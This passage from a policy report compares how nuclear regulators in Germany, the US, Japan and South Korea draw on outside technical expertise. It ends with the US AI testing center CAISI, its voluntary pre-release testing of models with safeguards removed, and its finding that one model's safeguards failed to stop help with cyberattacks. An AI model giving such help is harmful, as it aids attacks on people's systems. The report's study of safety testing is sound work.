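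The tax rule could make further cuts more damaging. In 2025 GRS earned 22.1 million euros from work other than its own research. If research grants fell by about 3 million euros and everything else stayed the same, research would no longer make up more than half of its revenue. GRS would then have to turn away paid work to keep its nonprofit status. It has warned that extensive job cuts and a loss of expertise would follow. GRS has an interest in protecting its budget, but the figures support its warning. In March 2026, research made up only 50.7 percent of the planned work program for the year.

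Germany still has about 30 power reactors that are being dismantled or waiting for it, and it needs a repository for high-level waste. Some expertise on operating reactors also applies to storing spent fuel, but experts have to adapt it. GRS wrote its code TESPA-ROD to calculate how fuel rods behave in operation and in accidents, and has since extended it to fuel that spends decades in storage. It tested the new version in a comparison with nine other organizations. Most results matched the measurements well, but two participants badly underestimated how far the metal tubes around the fuel would deform, because they had used models calibrated for operating reactors.

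Reactors in neighboring countries give Germany another reason to keep reactor specialists. GRS compared the EPR2, which France wants to build at Penly, with the original EPR. It found that the EPR2 has more varied cooling and emergency power systems but lacks the double containment. The EPR2 also has only three parallel trains of safety systems, so operators can no longer maintain them while the reactor runs. GRS also writes opinions for German state authorities when a plan abroad could affect Germany. It raised open questions about safety margins in Finland's plan to run two reactors at Olkiluoto for longer and at higher power, and challenged the assumed release of radioactive material in an accident.

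Work for foreign clients has not made up for the decline at home. It brought in 3.1 million euros in 2025, and its share of revenue was still below its 2019 level. GRS reports growing demand from abroad, but it has to compete for these contracts and may face heavy penalties for delays. Most paid reviews for foreign regulators also count against the research quota, so GRS can't simply replace lost research grants with them.

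Recruitment may be the hardest problem. Young specialists have fewer career prospects in a country without nuclear power, and GRS expects that universities may offer fewer courses. GRS keeps databases of past projects and trains staff from the authorities, but records are a poor substitute for engineers who have reviewed a running plant.

### Counting assessors who share their time

Counting only the environment ministry's nuclear staff would badly understate Germany's regulatory capacity. The IAEA treats the ministry, BASE and the state authorities as one regulator, and the TÜV organizations do most of the detailed assessment of plants. Federal staff numbers alone would also misrepresent the trend, because the ministry grew between 2008 and 2019 while the TÜV organizations were preparing to shrink.

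Counting all 354 GRS employees would overstate the support available to the federal authorities, because some work for BGE or foreign regulators and others manage research programs or handle administration. If staff were distributed in proportion to revenue, about 75 would be doing work commissioned directly by the ministry and its offices. This rough estimate leaves out the research that makes their advice valuable. Counting the nuclear engineers at the TÜV organizations would not be enough either, because an engineer who reviews a plant for a state may spend the rest of the year working for other clients. A fair comparison would need the number of staff-years each state uses under its framework agreement.

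## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own research office and many more engineers and scientists than the German federal authorities, but it still buys analysis from the Energy Department's national laboratories. The arrangement dates from 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over licensing and regulation, while the laboratories went to the agency that later became the Energy Department. Congress encouraged the NRC to keep using them without competitive bidding.

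*Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Callan, 1998) reported that the laboratories had carried out most of the NRC's research and technical assistance for more than 20 years. L. Joseph Callan, the NRC's senior manager, warned the commissioners in the paper that this dependence could become a problem if the NRC had to regulate the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories.

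### Which laboratory does what

Sandia, in New Mexico, develops two computer codes for the NRC. MELCOR calculates how a reactor core overheats and melts and how much radioactive material escapes. MACCS calculates where the material travels and how it affects people's health. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the risk models that NRC staff use to estimate how close an event at a plant came to damaging the core.

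Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, reviews the environmental effects of keeping reactors open for longer. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) examined the contracts, the laboratory had been doing this work under a single agreement since 1997. Pacific Northwest also worked with Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, on RASCAL, a code for estimating radiation doses during an emergency. Callan saw no viable alternative to these two laboratories for future updates of the code.

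Some of the laboratories' equipment, such as hot cells, would be even harder to replace than their experts. Hot cells are shielded rooms in which workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Callan put the cost of building and starting up such facilities at hundreds of millions of dollars.

In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with the laboratories, worth about $365 million. The research office had 119 of them, worth $151 million. The office for new reactors had only 11, but they were worth $147 million, so the laboratories were helping with applications as well as research. Most agreements ran for one to five years, so the NRC paid the laboratories much less than $365 million a year.

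### From a statement of work to a decision

The NRC (2017) set out its procedure for hiring a laboratory in a management directive. An office that needs an analysis appoints a technically qualified employee to manage the project. This manager first checks whether NRC staff, a company or the NRC's own federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could do the work. To choose a laboratory instead, the manager has to give a reason, such as a rare combination of skills, special equipment or knowledge gained in an earlier phase of the project.

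The project manager then writes a statement of work setting out the laboratory's tasks and deliverables. The laboratory's experts may explain their methods and equipment beforehand, but only the NRC may draft the statement. One NRC *Statement of Work (SOW)*, for managing and distributing the agency's older scientific software, lists the tasks, the expected reports, the kinds of staff required and the hours they would need. For projects of $150,000 or more, the manager also prepares a separate cost estimate to compare with the laboratory's price.

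If the NRC knows too little about a subject to specify the method, the directive recommends describing the result it wants and letting the laboratory choose the method. The NRC then benefits from the laboratory's expertise, but staff who could not have specified the method may also struggle to judge whether the laboratory chose a good one. The directive partly guards against this by requiring project managers to have enough technical knowledge to determine what the NRC needs.

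Once the NRC accepts the laboratory's proposal, its contracting officer signs an interagency agreement with the Energy Department. For recurring work, the NRC prefers a broad agreement that caps the total cost but commits no money. It then issues a funded order for each task. Agreements normally last no more than five years, and many are shorter. For example, an NRC *Interagency Agreement* (2017) with Oak Ridge ran for less than 16 months.

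The NRC pays the full cost of the work, including disposal of any radioactive waste the project must produce. The project manager checks the laboratory's monthly progress reports and its bills. In one agreement, the NRC committed $100,000. The laboratory could stop work when that money ran out, and any further work was at its own risk.

The laboratory usually delivers a technical report, and sometimes draft text for the NRC's safety evaluation. NRC staff review the product, decide what to use and make any resulting policy decisions. Laboratories are not allowed to use their technical reports to propose further work, which removes an incentive to find that more research is needed.

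### Staff, contracts and fees

In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC asked for $892.3 million and 2,606 staff-years, which was 8.1 percent less money and 7 percent fewer staff-years than Congress had approved for 2026. Fees from licensees and applicants would cover $756 million. Applicants generally pay for the review of their own applications, while annual fees on all licensees pay for most research. As in France, the industry therefore pays for much of the outside expertise but doesn't choose the experts.

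The budget tables combine salaries with contract support, so they do not show the laboratories' share or the price of a laboratory staff-year. Several budget lines that seem to consist almost entirely of salaries come to about $235,000 per staff-year, so the rough estimates in the table subtract that amount for each NRC staff-year. The remainder pays for contracts with laboratories, companies and universities, and probably for some equipment and software.

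| Million dollars, unless stated | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC total | 983.3 | 971.5 | 892.3 |
| NRC staff-years | 2,809 | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Reactor research | 65.4 | 61.7 | 50.7 |
| Reactor research staff-years | 163 | 156 | 134 |
| Reactor research after salaries (estimate) | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Licensing of new reactors | 37.4 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| New reactor licensing staff-years | 139 | 156 | 161 |
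| New reactor licensing after salaries (estimate) | 5 | 6 | 8 |

At an assumed $400,000 per laboratory staff-year, the $19 million left for reactor research in 2027 would pay for about 50 staff-years. Even if outside support for licensing doubled that figure, the total would be small compared with the NRC's own workforce. In France, by contrast, IRSN's support for ASN was more than three quarters the size of ASN's own staff. The NRC depends on the laboratories mainly for rare skills, computer codes and equipment, which staff-years measure poorly.

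### A study of severe accidents

The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) show how the NRC and a laboratory divide a large project. The NRC began the work in 2007 to estimate more realistically what a severe reactor accident would do to people nearby. Older studies had relied on less detailed models. The new study covered two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, which represent the two main types of American reactor.

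The NRC and Sandia started with a particular accident, such as a station blackout, in which a plant loses its normal and backup AC power. They used MELCOR to simulate the accident from the loss of cooling to the release of radioactive material. They then used MACCS to combine the release with data on the local population and emergency plans, and to estimate deaths from radiation soon after the accident and from cancer later.

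In its draft report, the NRC concluded that the accidents would cause essentially no immediate deaths. *Low risk from major accident consequences*, a World Nuclear News article, reported that the risk of dying from a cancer caused by such an accident was millions of times lower than the general risk of dying from cancer. That comparison includes the low probability of the accident, so it doesn't mean that an actual accident would do almost no harm. It also excludes other damage, such as the loss of homes and land.

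The first calculations used a best estimate for each input. The team later tested how much the results depended on these estimates. For a blackout at Peach Bottom in which the batteries work at first, it identified 21 important inputs to MELCOR and 20 groups of inputs to MACCS, and varied them together. It also analyzed a faster blackout at Surry and at a third plant, Sequoyah in Tennessee, where large baskets of ice cool the steam in the containment building. At Sequoyah, the team paid special attention to whether burning hydrogen could break the containment early.

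The NRC completed these calculations in 2017. They again gave an early death risk of essentially zero and a very low risk of cancer deaths, with smaller releases than in previous studies. But each of these analyses covered one accident scenario at one plant, so the results do not estimate the total risk from American reactors.

An independent committee of outside experts reviewed the original study, and the NRC published the committee's final letters with the report in November 2012. The NRC had also held public meetings near both plants and responded to comments on the draft. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of experts, reviewed the later work on uncertainty. These reviews mattered because the NRC and Sandia were using codes they had developed together and could have overlooked the same problems.

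The title page of the main report, Chang, Schaperow and colleagues' *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012), shows that all six authors worked for the NRC's research office. The NRC also listed the expertise its staff gained as a benefit of the project. Staff authorship is better evidence of core competence than a well-drafted contract, because the NRC's staff had to understand the laboratory's calculations well enough to explain and defend them.

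### The rules on conflicts of interest

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the NRC to disclose relevant interests. The NRC may sign an agreement only if it finds a conflict unlikely or concludes that the work is in the national interest anyway. These restrictions apply to the laboratories as well as to companies. A laboratory normally has to review its current and planned work, along with its work from the past five years, and report anything similar to the NRC's project.

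Under the NRC's directive, for example, a laboratory that developed an accident code should not review that code for the NRC, and one that has applied for approval of a reactor design should not review that reactor's control systems. The NRC considers such conflicts the hardest to remedy. It can move the project to another laboratory, stop the project, or ask the laboratory to give up the conflicting work. If nobody else can do work that the NRC regards as vital, its executive director may grant a waiver, preferably with a safeguard such as a review by independent experts. Waivers are supposed to be limited to "extraordinary circumstances".

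Disclosure works only if the contractor is candid. In 1992 and 1999, the NRC hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to help develop rules for releasing and recycling slightly radioactive material. The government later sued SAIC for failing to disclose conflicts of interest. A jury found the company liable, according to *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2009), but in 2013 the parties were still disputing whether it had knowingly made false claims. SAIC paid $1.5 million in a settlement that left liability undecided, ENR reported. By then the work was more than ten years old, so the lawsuit could do little to protect the advice the NRC had received.

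### A separate center for nuclear waste

The conflict was especially serious for nuclear waste. In the 1980s the Energy Department was preparing to apply for an NRC license for an underground repository, and Yucca Mountain in Nevada became the proposed site. The NRC expected the work before and during licensing to take 20 to 25 years. The Energy Department controlled the national laboratories and was paying the best-qualified ones to work on the repository. Many qualified companies also had contracts with the department or were competing for them.

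The NRC could have waived conflicts of interest, but it expected the licensing judges to be strict about them. Evidence from an adviser who also worked for the applicant might have damaged the agency's credibility. The NRC therefore decided to create its own federally funded research and development center. In 1987 it chose the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in San Antonio, Texas, to run the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. A conference paper from that year, *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, called the path to the contract "long and arduous".

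The NRC controls what work the center may do for others, which Callan thought essentially eliminated conflicts of interest. The long contract also let the center recruit specialists and train them in the NRC's way of working. But a dedicated center is expensive if the regulator needs some of its specialists only occasionally, and building expertise can take years. The center also depends on a steady supply of work. The repository project stalled, and the NRC's budgets for 2025 to 2027 contain no staff-years for high-level waste.

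The center survived by taking on other work. Southwest Research Institute's *Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA)* describes support for the NRC's wider mission and for other regulators, including foreign ones. The center works for the NRC under a charter contract and a second contract for work outside the charter. The additional work preserves expertise the NRC might need again, but Gallo lists such expansion, or "mission creep", among Congress's concerns about FFRDCs.

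The NRC has had some difficulty supervising the two contracts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Oversight of the Agency's Federally Funded Research and Development Center Contract* (2018) found that the NRC had met the requirements for renewing the center's contract, but recommended training contract managers in how the two contracts differ and how to check invoices. In 2023 the inspector general again found that the renewal met the rules and that the NRC could improve its administration of the contract, by then in its seventh renewal.

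### Could anyone replace the laboratories?

In the late 1990s the NRC and the Energy Department ran a pilot program to find out whether the NRC should regulate the department's nuclear facilities. If the NRC did so, the conflict of interest that had led to the creation of the San Antonio center could extend to much of the laboratories' other work. Without a waiver, a laboratory subject to a set of NRC rules could not help the NRC interpret those rules or apply them to others.

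The NRC therefore looked for alternatives to the laboratories in 28 technical areas. *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999) reported that 72 companies and universities made offers. They could replace the laboratories in 24 areas, but not in digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage or the behavior of nuclear fuel. In seven of the 24 areas, every suitable company or university had a possible conflict of interest of its own. One of the seven was criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions, where all the suitable companies had worked extensively at Energy Department sites.

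The survey is old, and the NRC assessed only organizations that replied to its notice, but it is a useful reminder that not all available experts are independent. William Travers, Callan's successor, proposed to keep using the laboratories, with waivers where necessary, and to consider expanding the San Antonio center for some work.

The inspector general's 2010 audit suggests that the NRC took these conflicts seriously. Of 37 agreements the auditors picked at random, 35 had records showing that staff had considered the issue. Staff had identified possible conflicts in six of them, and had resolved three and obtained waivers for the other three.

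The auditors found the NRC less careful about value for money. In 20 of 38 justifications, staff did not show why a laboratory was the better choice, and 32 did not show that anyone had considered a private company. The NRC also hadn't received any audits of the laboratories' costs, so it could not be sure it was paying the right amounts. The NRC's managers agreed with the findings. Under the 2017 directive, a contracting officer has to approve each justification, which should make it harder for an office to return to a familiar laboratory out of habit.

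### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders to speed up reactor construction. One of them, Executive Order 14300, requires the NRC to reform its regulations and shorten its reviews. The NRC has since aligned its licensing schedules with limits of 12 and 18 months. The order also requires the agency to speed up its review of designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. The NRC is to consider only risks "not already addressed" by those departments, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

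Two companion orders should increase the number of such designs. One requires the Defense Department to have an advanced reactor supplying power at a military base by 2028. The other requires the Energy Department to create a faster procedure so that suitable test reactors can operate at sites it owns or controls within two years. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025) sets out how the department will authorize reactors itself, including a readiness review. The order behind this standard also covers the national laboratories' procedures.

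In January 2026 the NRC gave its staff internal guidance for reviewing designs tested under these programs. In February it announced a reorganization around divisions for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each division will handle both licensing and inspection. The NRC planned to finish the reorganization by the end of September, according to World Nuclear News' *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launches reorganisation* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the new structure would allow "more efficient and timely decision making".

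The NRC is also getting smaller. Its 2025 budget provided for 2,921 staff-years, but it used only 2,809. Its request for 2027 is 315 staff-years below the 2025 budget and 18.2 percent below the 2018 level. The NRC attributes much of the latest cut to more efficient licensing and inspection, but it also plans to reduce research. In 2027 it expects to review seven applications to build advanced reactors and hold early discussions with 13 other potential applicants.

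The available figures do not show that the laboratories now do more of the NRC's reviews. By the estimates above, spending on outside support for licensing new reactors may rise by about $2 million in 2027, while outside spending on reactor research may fall by about $6 million. The planned research cuts would affect areas including computer models, very small reactors and earthquake protection. The NRC wants to move money from preparing for new technologies to reviewing applications.

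The laboratories may nevertheless become more important through the Energy Department's own approvals. If the department authorizes a test reactor with help from laboratory experts, and the NRC later accepts that part of the safety case, the laboratories will have influenced the license without working for the NRC. Their influence will depend on how often developers use this new route and how much of the department's review the NRC accepts.

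Supporters of the faster route argue that repeating a sound review wastes time and money. Running a reactor also provides better evidence than calculations alone, especially for a new design. The Energy Department and its laboratories have long experience with experimental reactors, and an NRC with fewer staff could concentrate on questions that the tests did not answer.

Critics worry that the Energy Department reviews the safety of the same reactors it is supposed to promote. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate these two roles. A test reactor that runs briefly at a remote federal site may also raise different safety questions from a commercial one that runs for decades near a town. NRC staff therefore need to decide which of the department's findings still apply, and a deadline makes it tempting to accept too many.

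The conflict-of-interest rules for contractors may offer little protection here. Section 170A covers research and technical support that the NRC arranges to receive. It probably does not cover a safety finding that the Energy Department made for its own purposes, even if the NRC could not have hired the same laboratory to make that finding. The NRC would then have to rely on its own staff to spot a biased or incomplete review, while cutting the research that helps them do so.

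## Japan: a support organization before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The operators could no longer cool the reactors, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), could draw on outside experts. Its support organization, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), employed slightly more people than NISA had working on nuclear safety.

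### NISA and JNES

The government set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body with a secretariat of about 100 people, checked NISA's reviews.

In 2002 it emerged that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Parliament responded that autumn with a law creating JNES, which opened in October 2003. JNES combined parts of three engineering and inspection bodies, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. It inspected plants, analyzed reactor designs, ran tests for new safety standards and helped NISA prepare for emergencies.

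In 2010, the Government of Japan reported under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that NISA had about 370 nuclear staff, including 110 stationed at nuclear sites. JNES had about 400 staff and received most of NISA's budget.

| Billion yen | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA's budget | 37.6 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Part passed on to JNES | 22.5 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| JNES's share | 60% | 60% | 64% |

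JNES's share for 2010 came to about 52 million yen per employee. That is far more than a salary, so JNES probably spent much of the money on tests and outside contracts. Operators also paid JNES fees for its inspections.

NISA and JNES divided the inspections. NISA's inspectors checked whether operators followed their approved operating rules. Operators inspected much of their own equipment, including welds, and JNES reviewed how they organized these inspections. JNES also carried out some of the inspections that the law required of the government.

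The review of Tsuruga Unit 1, the first Japanese reactor to reach 40 years of operation, shows how NISA and JNES shared the analysis. The operator submitted an assessment of how the plant was aging and a maintenance plan for the next ten years. JNES checked the assessment. NISA considered JNES's results, consulted a working group of outside experts and sent inspectors to examine the operator's records. It then told the operator which points needed more work, and accepted the plan once the operator had amended its report.

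JNES was independent of the operators but not of the ministry, METI. NISA set JNES's objectives, the METI minister approved its multi-year program, and a METI committee assessed its performance. A JNES expert who wanted to pursue an unwelcome question therefore depended on the goodwill of the people who would have to act on the answer.

### What NISA knew about tsunami and loss of power

In a station blackout, when a plant has lost all AC power, steam-driven pumps can still cool the core for a while. But the controls need batteries, and once those run down the core overheats. From 2006, JNES analyzed what earthquakes could do to each type of reactor, and its 2010 analysis for reactors like Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 included a station blackout.

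NISA also knew that a tsunami could cause such a blackout. The Japan Times (2012) reported that NISA discussed the danger with several utilities at a study session held after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. A paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-meter tsunami could flood Fukushima Daiichi's turbine buildings and disable the power equipment. In 2011 the water reached about 14 meters above sea level, 4 meters above the ground the reactors stood on.

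The parliamentary inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, found that NISA knew TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, yet gave the company no specific instructions. NISA had told operators that they need not consider a station blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the justification. NISA failed to respond to several requests for the evidence, so the commission had to use its legal powers to obtain it.

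NISA could have dealt with the tsunami risk under a program it began in 2006, which made operators recheck their plants against new earthquake standards. After an earthquake hit TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, NISA gave priority to the strength of buildings and equipment and left tsunamis for the final reports. The Fukushima accident happened before those reports were finished.

In NISA's defense, earthquake experts disagreed about how likely a large tsunami was. A government research body had concluded in 2002 that an earthquake large enough to cause such a tsunami could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Other seismologists expected such earthquakes only where they had happened before, and experts generally did not foresee a magnitude 9 earthquake. TEPCO estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed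 for, and considered the risk low.

NISA could have acted without settling that dispute. A plant can lose power for many reasons, and backup equipment on higher ground would have helped with most of them. The United States had ordered its plants to take extra precautions after the attacks of September 2001. The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed these measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them.

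### Was the adviser or the regulator at fault?

Some evidence suggests that JNES itself was weak. In 2009 it nearly certified nuclear fuel using an inspection manual that contained an error. Its inspectors had not checked the manual closely, and JNES later found that it had made the same mistake three times before. NISA ordered it to improve its procedures. In November 2011, JNES announced an independent committee to investigate how it had compiled its inspection documents. These are serious failings in an inspection body, but they concerned routine fuel checks and had no apparent connection with the flooding at Fukushima.

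JNES's analysts have a better record. After the accident, TEPCO blamed the tsunami and said it had found no earthquake damage to important safety equipment. JNES confirmed that a small coolant leak was possible at Unit 1, and the parliamentary commission cited this among its reasons for doubting TEPCO's account. JNES also had some standing abroad. In October 2010, less than five months before the accident, it hosted a conference on technical support organizations in Tokyo, with 229 participants and observers from 46 countries, according to the IAEA's *Challenges Faced by Technical and Scientific Support Organizations in Enhancing Nuclear Safety* (2011). However, hosting a conference is little evidence of the quality of an organization's work.

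The case against NISA is much stronger, because it failed to act on dangers it already knew about. A better support organization could have given NISA more precise calculations, but it had enough information in 2006 to ask TEPCO what the company would do if the power equipment flooded.

The official investigations disagreed about why it did not. The parliamentary commission blamed a lack of both expertise and independence. It argued that NISA's staff knew too little to challenge the operators, and that this led to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The commission called the regulators' independence from politicians, METI and the operators "a mockery".

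A government-appointed inquiry put more weight on NISA's workload and staffing. The Government of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the inquiry's final report, described NISA as moving from one incident to the next, with each accident or scandal requiring new investigations, reports and meetings with local residents. One study group on the use of risk analysis in regulation stopped work for nearly four years because NISA was busy checking the industry's records for falsification. NISA's leaders were also responsible for gas, explosives and mines, so an accident with a gas water heater could take up their time.

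METI moved most of its officials, including those at NISA, to a new post every two or three years. The ministry wanted them to gain broad experience, but the rotation left them little time to learn nuclear engineering. NISA also hired some specialists in mid-career, often from companies that supplied nuclear equipment. They brought useful knowledge, but regular hiring from suppliers also tied the agency more closely to the industry.

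NISA's reliance on JNES could hide these gaps. NISA officials were often too busy to attend IAEA meetings on safety standards, and JNES staff sometimes went in their place. JNES sent competent people, but NISA's officials missed the chance to hear how other regulators dealt with the same problems. A regulator needs core competence because its support organization can't use that knowledge on its behalf.

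The Government of Japan's investigators judged NISA's independence much less harshly than the parliamentary commission did. They considered NISA independent in practice because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. A 2007 IAEA review had also found NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency. But the parliamentary commission found that NISA had asked the companies it regulated to explain why it need not regulate them. If so, formal checks had not been enough to keep it independent. A lack of time and expertise can explain why NISA was slow to study tsunami, but it does not explain that request well.

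The same IAEA review had suggested changing how often NISA rotated its staff. NISA invited the reviewers back for February 2010, then postponed the visit because it had made too little progress and expected more work on earthquake safety. It had not invited them again before the accident. In an article on the lessons of Fukushima, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the nuclear regulator responded to an inadequate review by asking outsiders to assess the agency's abilities and then followed their advice.

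### One authority with about 1,000 staff

Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and replaced them with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The authority is led by a chairman and four commissioners, and it is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI but has the legal status of an independent commission. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the authority publishes its meetings with operators under set rules, and in 2015 it adopted a policy on a "no-return rule" meant to stop its officials from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Officials who can't return to METI have less reason to worry about offending it and more reason to become specialists.

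The 2012 law that created the authority also provided for the end of JNES, as a member of parliament recalled in a House of Representatives committee debate (*衆議院環境委員会速記録*, 2013). JNES closed on 28 February 2014 and its staff joined the authority the next day, according to ATOMICA (2014), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. Nearly 400 people transferred, bringing the authority's staff to about 1,000. The transferred staff still mainly did inspections and safety analysis, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the authority needed them at once because operators had applied to restart reactors at 17 plants.

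| | Staff |
|---|---|
| NISA, nuclear safety, 2010 | about 370 |
| JNES, 2010 | about 400 |
| Secretariat of the Nuclear Safety Commission, before the accident | about 100 |
| Nuclear Regulation Authority, March 2014 | about 1,000 |

The new regulator had nearly three times as many staff as the old one had four years earlier, but the number of experts in the whole system rose much less. The three older bodies together already had about 870 people, and the new authority also took over tasks such as radiation monitoring from the education ministry.

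The merger addressed one of NISA's weaknesses by bringing engineers with years of experience in safety analysis into the regulator itself, where some could rise to senior posts. It did less for independence, which depended on the move out of METI and the new rules on staff. The parliamentary commission had warned that changing the names of institutions would not solve the problem, and a regulator can still ignore experts after hiring them. France merged its regulator and its main adviser in 2025 without having had a comparable failure, so the Japanese merger is weak support for the French one.

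### What reviewers found later

An IAEA team led by Philippe Jamet, a commissioner of the French regulator, returned in January 2016. It found that Japan had improved its nuclear regulation since the accident but still needed better inspections and more competent staff. Jamet called the inspection rules "very complex and very rigid" and said that inspectors should be able to go wherever they wanted at any time, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). The authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism. A Japanese official who had assisted the team said that the IAEA had raised the same problem with inspections in 2007 and that Japan had never acted on it.

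This was a disappointing result nearly two years after the merger. JNES's inspectors had joined the authority, but they still worked under rules that fixed what they inspected and when. Japan changed the system in April 2020 to give inspectors freer access. The IAEA's follow-up review again included a policy discussion on human resources, technical expertise and research infrastructure, so staffing was evidently still a concern.

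The authority opened its own training center in March 2014, when it absorbed JNES, but it also uses outside support. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a large public research body, has a safety research center that does experiments and analysis for the authority. The agency also owns nuclear facilities that the authority regulates, including the closed Fugen reactor. The authority therefore has to judge the safety of an organization whose help it needs, much as the NRC would if it regulated the American national laboratories.

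Some of the authority's staff are seconded from private companies. In January 2026 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, argued that these secondments cast doubt on the authority's independence from operators (CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026)). The concern is reasonable, given how close NISA was to the companies it oversaw.

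### South Korea keeps its experts outside

In response to Fukushima, South Korea set up a separate regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, in 2011. Unlike Japan, it kept its support organization, KINS, outside the regulator. The commission makes the decisions, but KINS, with 530 staff in 2015, was several times its size.

Most of South Korea's regulatory expertise is therefore outside the regulator, as Japan's was before 2014. The commission's small staff need to recognize important warnings from KINS and be free to act on them when an operator or a ministry objects.

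## The United States: a small AI testing center with laboratories around it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier AI models for the US government. It is closer to a nuclear technical support organization than to a regulator, though there is no AI regulator for it to support. It can't license a model, order changes to it or block its release, and AI companies choose whether to let it test their models. Like South Korea's nuclear commission, CAISI is much smaller than the organizations whose expertise it borrows.

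### An office without a statute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and agencies began to adopt it after Executive Order 14434 of September 29, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026.

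No statute defines CAISI's duties. Many come from Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave the center 17 tasks, including national security evaluations, voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competition, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. A president can therefore change these duties without Congress, although some members want to write the center's role into law.

CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. That figure, from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, combines the $10 million that Congress appropriated with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The NRC asked for more than three times as much for reactor research alone in 2027.

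NIST lists six teams at CAISI but gives no headcount. The teams work on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier models, and partnerships. If each employee costs about $235,000 a year, the estimate used above for the NRC, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 64 people and leave nothing for computing. The real headcount is probably lower, unless other agencies lend it staff. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September.

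The center has some well-known experts, such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, but it has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after Burns took the job. The publication Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

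### Testing by agreement

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from its time as the AI Safety Institute. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release. The developer often supplies a version with reduced safeguards or none, because a normal model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers would then not see what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified facilities. CAISI shares what it learns with the company, which decides what to change.

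One model CAISI has tested is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished testing it 22 days later and found that its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to those of one from February 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). CAISI could test the model without Z.ai's cooperation because the company had published its weights, the numbers needed to run it, but testing an unreleased American model requires the developer's cooperation.

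An AI company that dislikes CAISI's findings can stop sharing its models, whereas EDF had to help pay for its reviewers whatever they found. CAISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, especially since Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. A voluntary system may have advantages too, because companies might be slower to hand over unreleased models without safeguards if they thought the tester could punish them for the results.

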